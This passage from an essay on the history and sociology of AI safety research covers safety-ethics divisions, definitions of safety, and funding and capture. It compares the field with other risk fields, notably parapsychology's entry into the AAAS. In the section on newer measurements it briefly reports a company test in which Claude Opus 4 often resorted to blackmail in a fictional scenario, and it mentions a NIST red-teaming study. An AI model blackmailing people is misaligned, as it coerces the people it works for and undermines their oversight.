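Roytburg and Miller also measured the separation between safety and ethics researchers. They sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by keywords and mapped who had written with whom. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same group. This is weak evidence of hostility, because specialists in most subjects write mainly with one another. Their other results also suggest a smaller gap. Just over half of these researchers had used keywords from both fields. A chain of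 up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics specialists, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

Some critics of AI safety felt unwelcome in computer science too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the *First Monday* issue that included Ahmed's article wrote that a small group of industrialists seemed to constrain what people could say in the discipline's publications. If they are right, a study of computing conferences will miss some of the strongest criticism.

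Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend working on these shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements, and they warn against "compartmentalised coexistence", in which both groups attend the same event and talk past each other. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI could end up this way. Roytburg and Miller presented their findings to its members and pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

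### Who counts as a safety researcher?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think that part of the problem is the definition. They compare three:

- The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
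- The Engineering Conception includes research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

Each definition admits different people, as a few examples show:

| Research | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking hiring software for racial bias | In | Out | Depends on the method |
| Arguing that advanced AI would seek power | In | In | Out |
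| Estimating how often a model helps someone make a bioweapon | In | In | In |
| Asking who has a right to govern through AI | Out | Out | Out |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers often endorse the first definition but act on the second. The Alignment Forum, for example, cites the threat that powerful AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that how AI safety is defined affects who works together, who gets money and whom governments consult. They argue that the first definition is best because it explains what existing safety research has in common and would encourage people to judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

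The second reason is less likely to persuade someone who expects extinction. That person could accept the broad definition and still spend all the money on catastrophic risk, because the disagreement is about how likely and how bad the different harms are. Advocates of AI safety might also be wary of a broader definition because of what one did to Drexler's warning.

Adopting a broad definition of safety also doesn't guarantee that researchers will join the field. An expert on biased software may not want to be called a safety researcher, especially by people who until recently excluded such work. Even the broad definition leaves out some of what ethics researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of preventing harm, and that work on accountability is mainly about justice for people who have already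 been harmed.

### Gender, country and discipline

Available evidence suggests that the field is mostly male and concentrated in two countries. About 125 alignment researchers responded to the survey in Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and roughly nine in ten were men. Among MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24, there were about four men for every woman. Newcomers may therefore include a larger share of women than established researchers do, though a volunteer survey and a fellowship's own records are not strictly comparable.

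Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, reviewed papers on global catastrophic and existential risks of all kinds. They found far more male authors than female ones. Most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and a small set of authors had written much of it. Jehn and colleagues recommended new conferences, and possibly new journals, partly to bring scattered researchers together. If the same small set of authors organises these, they may not bring in many new people.

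Evidence on members' academic disciplines is indirect. About three quarters of MATS's summer 2026 applicants chose the experimental track and a fifth chose policy and strategy, although they could choose more than one. There seem to be no good public data on the nationality or social class of people in the student groups, or on how many leave because they disagree with the arguments. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers who turned down invitations to the movement's conferences, so their reasons are known mainly from those who published them.

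### Taking part without believing

People can take part in a field without accepting its central claim, as chemists did at Foresight's conferences and as Dietterich could with his Musk grant. They often have practical reasons for joining. Saphra and a co-author gave such reasons as part of their explanation for academics' growing interest in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

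Many AI researchers also support the work without doing it themselves. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a preprint on Grace's 2023 survey, respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and most thought an outcome as bad as extinction was unlikely. Even the alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally did not expect human-level AI within five years.

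Counts of published papers can therefore mislead in both directions. Roytburg and Miller's network leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it misses a researcher who is convinced that AI will cause extinction but publishes only on LessWrong. It could also count a student as a safety specialist for writing two conference papers on reward hacking to improve a CV.

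## Money, capture and political backlash

Almost everyone who studies a neglected danger takes money from someone who already cares about it. James Martin paid for FHI, NASA paid for exobiology, and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Capture means that a party with its own interest steers a field's questions or conclusions. A grant alone doesn't show this, but critics often offer no evidence beyond the donor's identity.

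### A test for capture

Four questions get closer to the truth:

- Which questions does the funder pay for, and which does it leave out?
- Can the funder stop researchers from publishing?
- Have the researchers published results that go against the funder's interest?
- Can readers find out who paid?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can fail on all four without anyone committing fraud. In what the paper calls industrial selection, a company funds only scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on a product, and half of them use methods that tend to find harm. The company gives grants to 20 of the other half, who can then publish two papers each. The literature now gains 50 papers a year that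 use methods that tend to find harm and 70 that don't, although no researcher has changed their mind or hidden anything.

The third question is harder to apply than it looks, because researchers can be stricter about evidence of harm than about evidence of benefit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. One, on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. The other found that people who left Facebook before the 2020 US election voted for Trump 2.6 per cent less. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the *p*-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the first study's threshold. The correction is good practice, but it is misleading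 if researchers apply it only when they are looking for harm.

### Grants to Georgetown and Johns Hopkins

Open Philanthropy's two largest university commitments for work on emerging risks were probably to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had run the outbreak exercises Dark Winter and Event 201. CSET would not have existed without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the $55 million grant that launched it. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. According to CSET, a third round of funding brought the total to more than $100 million.

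The Johns Hopkins centre was almost twenty years old when Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million, then the donor's largest biosecurity grant (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017). Open Philanthropy gave it a larger grant in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*) and later added $10 million.

| Centre | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
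| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launching the centre, over five years |
| CSET | Third round | $42 million | Running it through 2025 |
| Johns Hopkins | January 2017 | $16 million | General support and other work, over three years |
| Johns Hopkins | September 2019 | $20.2 million | Biosecurity and global catastrophic risks, over three years |
| Johns Hopkins | Probably February 2020 | $1.9 million | Four doctoral and four master's students, and staff to advise them |
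| Johns Hopkins | After February 2020 | $3.9 million | Doctoral programme and scholarships |
| Johns Hopkins | After September 2019 | $10 million | Biosecurity and pandemics, over three years |

The Johns Hopkins grants in the table total about $52 million. Open Philanthropy also paid for the time faculty spent advising the students, so its funding helped shape who would enter the field as well as what people already in it studied.

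Open Philanthropy is good at disclosing its grants. Anyone can look up the amounts, which is how critics know them. People listening to a grant recipient may still not hear about the funding when it matters. In June 2023, Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, and Dewey Murdick of CSET both testified about AI to the House science committee (witness list in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Both organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy. House rules require witnesses to declare federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not grants from private foundations.

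Open Philanthropy influenced which questions the two centres studied, but there is no public evidence that it could block their reports. It listed the CSET grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and few universities would have funded a centre of that size on the subject themselves. CSET's researchers have also studied computer chips, Chinese technology policy and the AI workforce, so their work went beyond the donor's main concern.

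It is hard to say which findings would go against a philanthropist's interests. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A finding that AI companies need strict regulation might cost him money but confirm his beliefs. A finding that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe would go against those beliefs, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published arguments of roughly that kind while Open Philanthropy was its main donor. This is good evidence that one institute was free to disagree with its funder, but it doesn't show that the next applicant with such views would get a grant.

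CSET had other supporters. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $3 million grant in March 2022 for the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity. But that was only about a thirtieth of what Open Philanthropy had given. A centre that depends so heavily on one donor has reason to keep that donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything.

### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund that February to support work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. By the summer it had made more than 250 grants and investments worth about $130 million. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

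Grantees who were waiting for money had to find it elsewhere or drop their plans. Those who had already received it risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy court can recover payments that a company made while it was insolvent, even from a charity that didn't know about the insolvency. In December FTX's new managers asked recipients to return donations. Stanford had received about $5.5 million from FTX and related organisations, mostly for research on preventing pandemics, and said in 2023 that it would return all of it. The gifts were especially awkward for Stanford because Bankman-Fried's parents taught law there.

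A risk movement gains credibility from a university's reputation, but here the donor's reputation damaged the university. Stanford could afford to repay the money, while a young researcher who had already spent a grant on a year's salary was in a much worse position.

The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which within days invited applications from grantees who had lost funding. The offer was generous and probably saved some good projects, but applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down now had fewer other funders to approach. By the test's first question, this greater dependence was a step towards capture, although nobody intended it.

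### The tobacco comparison

Company money raises a more familiar worry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which began paying for health research in the 1950s after articles linking smoking to cancer alarmed its customers. The industry's research council eventually boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was sound, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected any that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive and supported work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

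Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar ties in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked professors' websites and CVs for any grant or award ever received from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last column below shows how far the true share could be from the reported one, because they could not establish some professors' funding.

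| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Including doctoral funding and past jobs, even internships, raised the share with financial ties to companies to 84 per cent of all professors with known histories and 97 per cent of those who had written about ethics. Company money is therefore common in the four elite departments, but these figures don't show that companies seek out ethicists, because professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general.

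Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Historians know what tobacco executives wanted because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. For technology companies there are only scattered leaks, such as Google's instruction to its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla also write that they want readers to apply their disgust at tobacco funding to technology funding, which is a reason to be careful with the analogy. Another reason is that AI has many benefits, while cigarettes have few to set against the deaths they cause.

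### Newer measurements

Later researchers have counted papers instead of professors and found a smaller share. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. This is compatible with the earlier result, which counted a professor as funded after a single award in twenty years, even though most of that professor's papers will have had other support.

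The 9 per cent is a minimum, because many researchers don't acknowledge their funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research website named more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, while a search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company. The gap doesn't measure concealment, because it compares people with papers and some grants produce no paper. But the team also found authors who reported company funding and still declared no competing interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing has a conflict of interest, and takes no position on whether that is bad.

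None of these studies isolates AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, although it tracks who wrote the papers, not who funded them. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The universities published more of the papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities.

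Companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglected what happens after release, when a product might mislead a patient or become addictive, because findings about such harms could bring lawsuits. Their keyword count supports this only weakly, since 4 per cent of companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and effects, compared with only 6 per cent of universities' papers. Commercial pressure can hardly explain why academics neglected the subject almost as much. A lack of data might, since outsiders can't see how customers use a company's products.

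Companies' power to stop publication is clearer. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of language models or remove its employees' names. She objected and left the company; she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Google's internal review let managers intervene before any journal or conference published the paper. University researchers who rely on a company's data or work with its staff may face a similar review. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of industry research but valued the industry's data and talent, which universities can't easily replace.

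AI companies publish bad news about their own products. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. A tobacco company that reported harm from its cigarettes would clearly have been acting against its interest. An AI company's interest is less clear, because a frightening result also suggests that its product is powerful and supports the case for rules it may want. The test's third question works best when everyone agrees which result would hurt the funder.

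### Governments

Officials gave AI safety research a large role in 2023. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that led to a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Britain set up its own institute around the same time. Both tested new models before companies released them.

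The movement never fully settled what "safety" covered. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls it a boundary object, a concept loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate on. Biden's 2023 executive order used the term for civil rights, jobs, biological weapons and competition with China. A California bill the next year used it mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses. The loose concept helped the movement get into government, but it also meant that the next officials could change what "safety" covered and keep much of the administrative structure.

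President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. In March NIST dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In May the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to use the U.S. AI Safety Institute against the threat from Chinese AI. In June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its own institute and said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

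An elected government may decide what its agencies study, so new priorities alone aren't capture. Suppressing results is more serious. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had completed but never published a study in which participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. People involved told the magazine that the agency feared a clash with the incoming administration, though NIST may have had other reasons. Even so, this is a more specific allegation of withheld safety findings than critics have made against Open Philanthropy.

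### The argument about eugenics

The broadest attack on the movement came from Gebru and Émile Torres, who had found Bostrom's old email. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, introduces the article as an answer to why companies want to build artificial general intelligence.

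Gebru and Torres trace that ambition to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that transhumanists kept the aim of producing superior beings but changed the method, first to genetic engineering and then to machines. People who believe the technology will either save or destroy everyone have a reason to build it before somebody else does. Talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" also lets companies avoid responsibility for the people they are harming now. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, since engineers can't test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the argument for a general audience.

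Some of this history is well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's email and his membership of the Extropians' mailing list are on record. Many people and donors appear in several of the seven groups. The further claim that eugenic attitudes shape AI safety research today rests more on association. A student who joined a reading group in 2026 to work on reward hacking may never have heard of Huxley. The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true, and a machine could escape human control regardless of what its first critics believed about heredity.

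However, origins can affect whose harms researchers notice. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the models had to put each paper into a single category, and their definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper about racial harm would normally count as ethics, however dangerous the harm was, so the safety category was bound to contain few such papers. Silva makes a stronger point about AI companies' own safety frameworks, which are public and can be read without a classifier. These frameworks set out the dangers that would make a company add safeguards or stop. Most of those reviewed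 cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

### Funded advisers in Washington

Reporters in Washington focused more on donors than on philosophy. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies, mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows' salaries. Critics quoted in such reports thought that these advisers drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms to hypothetical catastrophes. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licences for advanced AI, would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial or personal ties.

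In December 2023, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* reported that RAND had played an important advisory role in Biden's executive order. *Politico* had found that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

The payments are undisputed, but the evidence of influence is weaker. Open Philanthropy lists grants to Georgetown of $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 in 2022 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, and a $2.5 million gift to RAND in 2025. A fellow in a senator's office can draft a question or suggest a witness, but the senator has other staff, and published grant records don't show what the fellow advised. To show influence, reporters would need evidence such as a clause that a fellow drafted and a committee adopted.

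Outside groups have also long paid for congressional advisers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and in 2023 it used money from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to support fellows working on AI. By the test's first question, the fellows these companies funded deserve at least as much suspicion as Open Philanthropy's, because the companies stood to gain or lose directly from the laws under discussion.

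### The House science committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund research for the new AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). The press report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND.

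The lawmakers objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants, and they criticized the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that groups outside government often "hide behind secrecy" and that findings in the field tended to cite one another without being revised in response to outside experts. They also pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define and measure safety, in a passage quoted by AIPressRoom.

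A risk movement could answer this attack more easily than the others by changing its habits. In their letter, the lawmakers asked for open competition and peer review, as any science funder would. They did not say that AI was harmless or that the researchers were corrupt. Their complaint about quality was broad, though, and a field that was publishing at major conferences by 2023 had some outside review. Five days after the letter, NIST asked the public for information about how to evaluate AI models, although it may have planned to do so anyway. Data & Society, whose researchers studied present harms, then cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to argue for methods that would protect people's rights.

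### "Regulatory capture"

A different accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

People began to make this accusation about AI soon after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 to license powerful models. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists supported banning alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. That October LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would shut out open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's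 adviser on AI, said Anthropic was running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy.

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The accusation of regulatory capture then spread. Within a week, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supported regulation but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

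Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed plan on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Sacks again called it regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, treated the companies' statements as sincere. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that the companies might just want to block new competitors.

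Critics are guessing at why AI companies publicly asked for regulation. Nobody has produced a memo in which an AI company plans to use safety rules against its rivals. There isn't yet a powerful AI regulator to capture either, so the charge is a prediction about what such an agency would become. The best documentation of company lobbying, which *Time* obtained in June 2023, instead shows that OpenAI had asked European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law while Altman was calling for regulation in public. That is ordinary lobbying against costly rules, and it suggests that critics should read what companies tell officials as well as what they tell reporters.

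It also matters whom each rule would hurt. Suppose an audit costs $10 million. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that makes $100 million, so requiring the same audit of every company would protect the leaders. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting companies that don't build the most powerful models. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build its successor would hurt the leaders most, since they have the strongest models, and it might let rivals catch up. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of rule, and the accusation fits the audits much better than the wait.

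### Funding, belief and the critics' interests

Defenders of donor-funded research often reply that the researchers held their views before they were funded. Inglesby was already director of what is now the Johns Hopkins centre when he helped found the Cambridge Working Group in 2014, more than two years before Open Philanthropy's $16 million. Bostrom wrote about existential risk before he met James Martin. This is a good answer to the claim that donors bought these people's opinions. It doesn't answer the charge of industrial selection, which assumes that the scientists are sincere, because a donor can change a field by choosing which of them get to hire students.

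Another reply is that few others would pay for this research, and FHI's early trouble with academic funders supports that claim. If Open Philanthropy had stayed away to avoid suspicion, some of the research would not exist. This argument justifies the early grants better than the later ones. Once a subject has conferences, journals and interested governments, a donor worried about capture could give some of the money to a body that chooses projects independently, or pay for research by sceptics.

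Critics also have interests. LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models, and restrictions on doing so would have hurt it. Sacks is a venture capitalist. A 2024 paper urged lawmakers to base AI policy on science and evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) finds that five of that paper's seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five included a Meta vice president and the co-founders of several AI start-ups. Abdalla and Abdalla note that even Google dismissed a watchdog group's research because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the group. Gebru's institute has also received foundation grants, as have Strauss and colleagues, though their donors don't sell AI.

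Readers have reason to check an argument when the person making it has an interest in the conclusion, though the interest doesn't make the argument wrong. They can do this only if they know about the interest. One of the fullest disclosures is in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that follows RAND's conflict-of-interest rules. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The disclosure names their employer, lists the recommendations that match its services, and states that adopting those recommendations could "expand the market" for what Irregular sells.

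## Did the venues produce the credibility?

All four fields gained standing after their advocates began using academic venues, but other events in the same years could also have contributed. Someone mailed anthrax spores to senators, computers became able to write, and American officials looked for new reasons to fund physics and chemistry. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the conferences, the best available evidence is the order of events and the experience of other subjects that held conferences and fared differently.

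### Four rival explanations

Each of the main alternatives predicts a different order of events:

- If an outside event was responsible, money and attention should rise within months of the shock, even in places where nobody had held a conference.
- If governments created the demand, officials should have had a problem to solve before the experts met, and should often have called the meeting themselves.
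- If popular books and fiction were responsible, the public and politicians should have taken up the idea before most scientists did.
- If technical results were responsible, specialists should have changed their minds soon after an experiment or a new machine, whether or not they had met the advocates.

If the venues produced most of the credibility, acceptance should have followed them with little contribution from these other factors, and it should have begun among the people who attended.

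| Field | First academic venue | Outside event | First large public funding | Acceptance by the main discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 1987 symposium at MIT; 1989 research conference | None of comparable size | 2000, National Nanotechnology Initiative | 1990s for research on small structures; never for molecular manufacturing |
| Astrobiology | 1958–59, expert panels at MIT and Stanford | Sputnik, 1957; Martian meteorite, 1996 | Early 1960s, from NASA | Partial by 1973; broad after 1998 |
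| Biosecurity (bioterrorism) | 1998, Johns Hopkins centre | Tokyo nerve gas attack, 1995; anthrax letters, 2001 | 2000 for smallpox vaccine; far more after 2001 | Public health physicians led it from the start |
| AI risk | 2005, Future of Humanity Institute; 2006 Stanford summit | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2023, British and American safety institutes | Began in 2015–16; still partial |

In nanotechnology, thirteen years passed between the first symposium and the national programme, with no shock in between. Popular storytelling, which Granqvist and Laurila thought mattered more than the meetings, fits this slow pace, and so does technical progress. In 1989, for example, IBM researchers used a scanning microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Britain had started a government programme in 1988, before Foresight's first research conference, so research on very small structures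 would almost certainly have received public money without Drexler's meetings.

Government demand explains astrobiology's credibility better than academic venues do. Lederberg's panels met at universities, but they began after Sputnik and advised NASA, a new agency that needed advice. The claim that a Martian meteorite held signs of life can't explain the field's later revival, because NASA had chosen the name "astrobiology" and a lead centre the year before the claim was announced.

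A historian can make the biosecurity timeline support more than one explanation, because there are several events to choose from. The largest sums followed the anthrax letters, which seems to fit the outside-event explanation. But the government had ordered smallpox vaccine the year before, and interest in Washington had been growing since a cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Fiction may have helped too, since *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack on New York, worried President Clinton enough that he asked experts about it.

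Many leading AI researchers signed the mild 2015 letter almost eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain their signatures. Selman's explanation, that machines had begun to see and hear, fits those dates. Governments acted later but much faster. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Some scientists also went further than before. Geoffrey Hinton had signed the 2015 letter but began to warn prominently about extinction only in 2023, and said the abilities of newer language models had changed his mind.

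These explanations can also work together. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often keep a proposal ready until a crisis or a change of government makes officials want one. A university centre might therefore have no visible effect for years, then matter a great deal within a week when such a moment arrives. The venue would influence whom officials consulted more than whether they acted. Henderson's move from Johns Hopkins to the health department after the anthrax letters supports this. So does the career of Paul Christiano, who attended the Puerto Rico meeting, advised Britain's AI taskforce in 2023 and took a senior post at the American institute in 2024. But Christiano had also led research at OpenAI, which would probably have qualified him for these roles on its own.

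### Parapsychology joins the AAAS

Parapsychologists study claimed abilities such as telepathy and moving objects by thought. J. B. Rhine ran a well-known laboratory at Duke University from the 1930s, and researchers founded the Parapsychological Association in 1957. They hoped to join the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), partly because some feared they would lose their university jobs over their interest in parapsychology.

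E. Douglas Dean, a chemist, led the campaign, and his account of it appears in *The PA-AAAS Issue* of Mindfield, the association's bulletin. Applications failed in 1963, 1967 and 1968. For the fourth, in 1969, Dean used the subject's existing academic venues to try to get into a more important one. He sent each of twelve committee members about four and a half pounds of material, including research papers, a list of about 50 university theses, and notices of symposia on parapsychology at places such as MIT.

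The AAAS council voted on 30 December. One member objected that the phenomena did not exist. The chairman, Bentley Glass, reported that the committee thought parapsychologists might be studying something that did not exist, but that they used scientific methods and let critics join. The anthropologist Margaret Mead replied that scientists had often studied things the establishment did not believe existed. Dean, watching from the back, estimated that 160 to 180 members voted in favour and 30 to 35 against.

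The council had approved the association's methods without endorsing telepathy. Dean nevertheless titled his account "Parapsychology is now a Recognized Science". He expected safer university posts, more members and perhaps more money. The association sponsored four symposia at AAAS meetings between 1970 and 1975, and its researchers took part in four more by 1993.

Wheeler, one of the best-known physicists in the United States, had voted against the association as a member of the AAAS board. At the annual meeting in January 1979, he found himself on a panel with three researchers who studied the paranormal. He added an appendix, "Drive the Pseudos Out of the Workshop of Science", to his paper, and The New York Review of Books printed it that May. Wheeler wrote that when a pseudoscience shares a platform with science, it is bound to gain prestige and science is bound to lose it. He objected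 to the use of the AAAS's name in requests for money, but not to anyone doing or publishing the research. He proposed that parapsychologists supply one, two or three "battle-tested findings" as a condition of membership.

Defenders of the research replied in The New York Review of Books that experiments, not an expulsion, should settle the matter. Wheeler's campaign to have the Parapsychological Association expelled failed. Almost thirty years later, the physicist Sean Carroll complained in a 2008 post on Preposterous Universe, *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience*, that the association still displayed its affiliation prominently on its home page. Carroll noted that societies for palaeontology and the study of algae did not do the same.

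The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch offered an explanation for such disputes in their 1979 essay "The Construction of the Paranormal". They distinguished two forums in which scientists argue. The constitutive forum consists of theories, experiments and learned journals, which are supposed to decide what counts as knowledge. The contingent forum consists of things that are not supposed to decide this, such as gossip, popular articles, fundraising and membership of professional bodies. Parapsychologists tried to win in the constitutive forum by using statistics and careful controls. Their critics often responded with ridicule, flat disbelief or suggestions of fraud. Collins and Pinch, who took no side on whether telepathy exists, argued that these contingent tactics affected what scientists accepted as knowledge.

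One dispute shows the value and limits of this analysis. In 1955 George Price published a nine-page article in *Science* describing how the British experimenter Samuel Soal could have faked his results with the help of his colleagues. Price had no evidence that Soal had done so, and apologised in 1972. A few years later, other researchers found signs in Soal's data that he had probably cheated, though in a different way. It was reasonable to be suspicious of such surprising results, even without evidence of fraud.

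AAAS affiliation belongs mostly to the contingent forum, which helps explain why it changed so little. Parapsychologists had much else that a new field might want. According to the Parapsychological Association (1979), John F. Kennedy University in California offered the first accredited American graduate degree in the subject. Princeton's engineering school housed a parapsychology laboratory from 1979 to 2007. In 2018 *American Psychologist*, a leading journal, published a review that defended the evidence for parapsychological phenomena. Most psychologists and physicists still do not accept that telepathy exists, mainly because they don't think anyone has produced it reliably.

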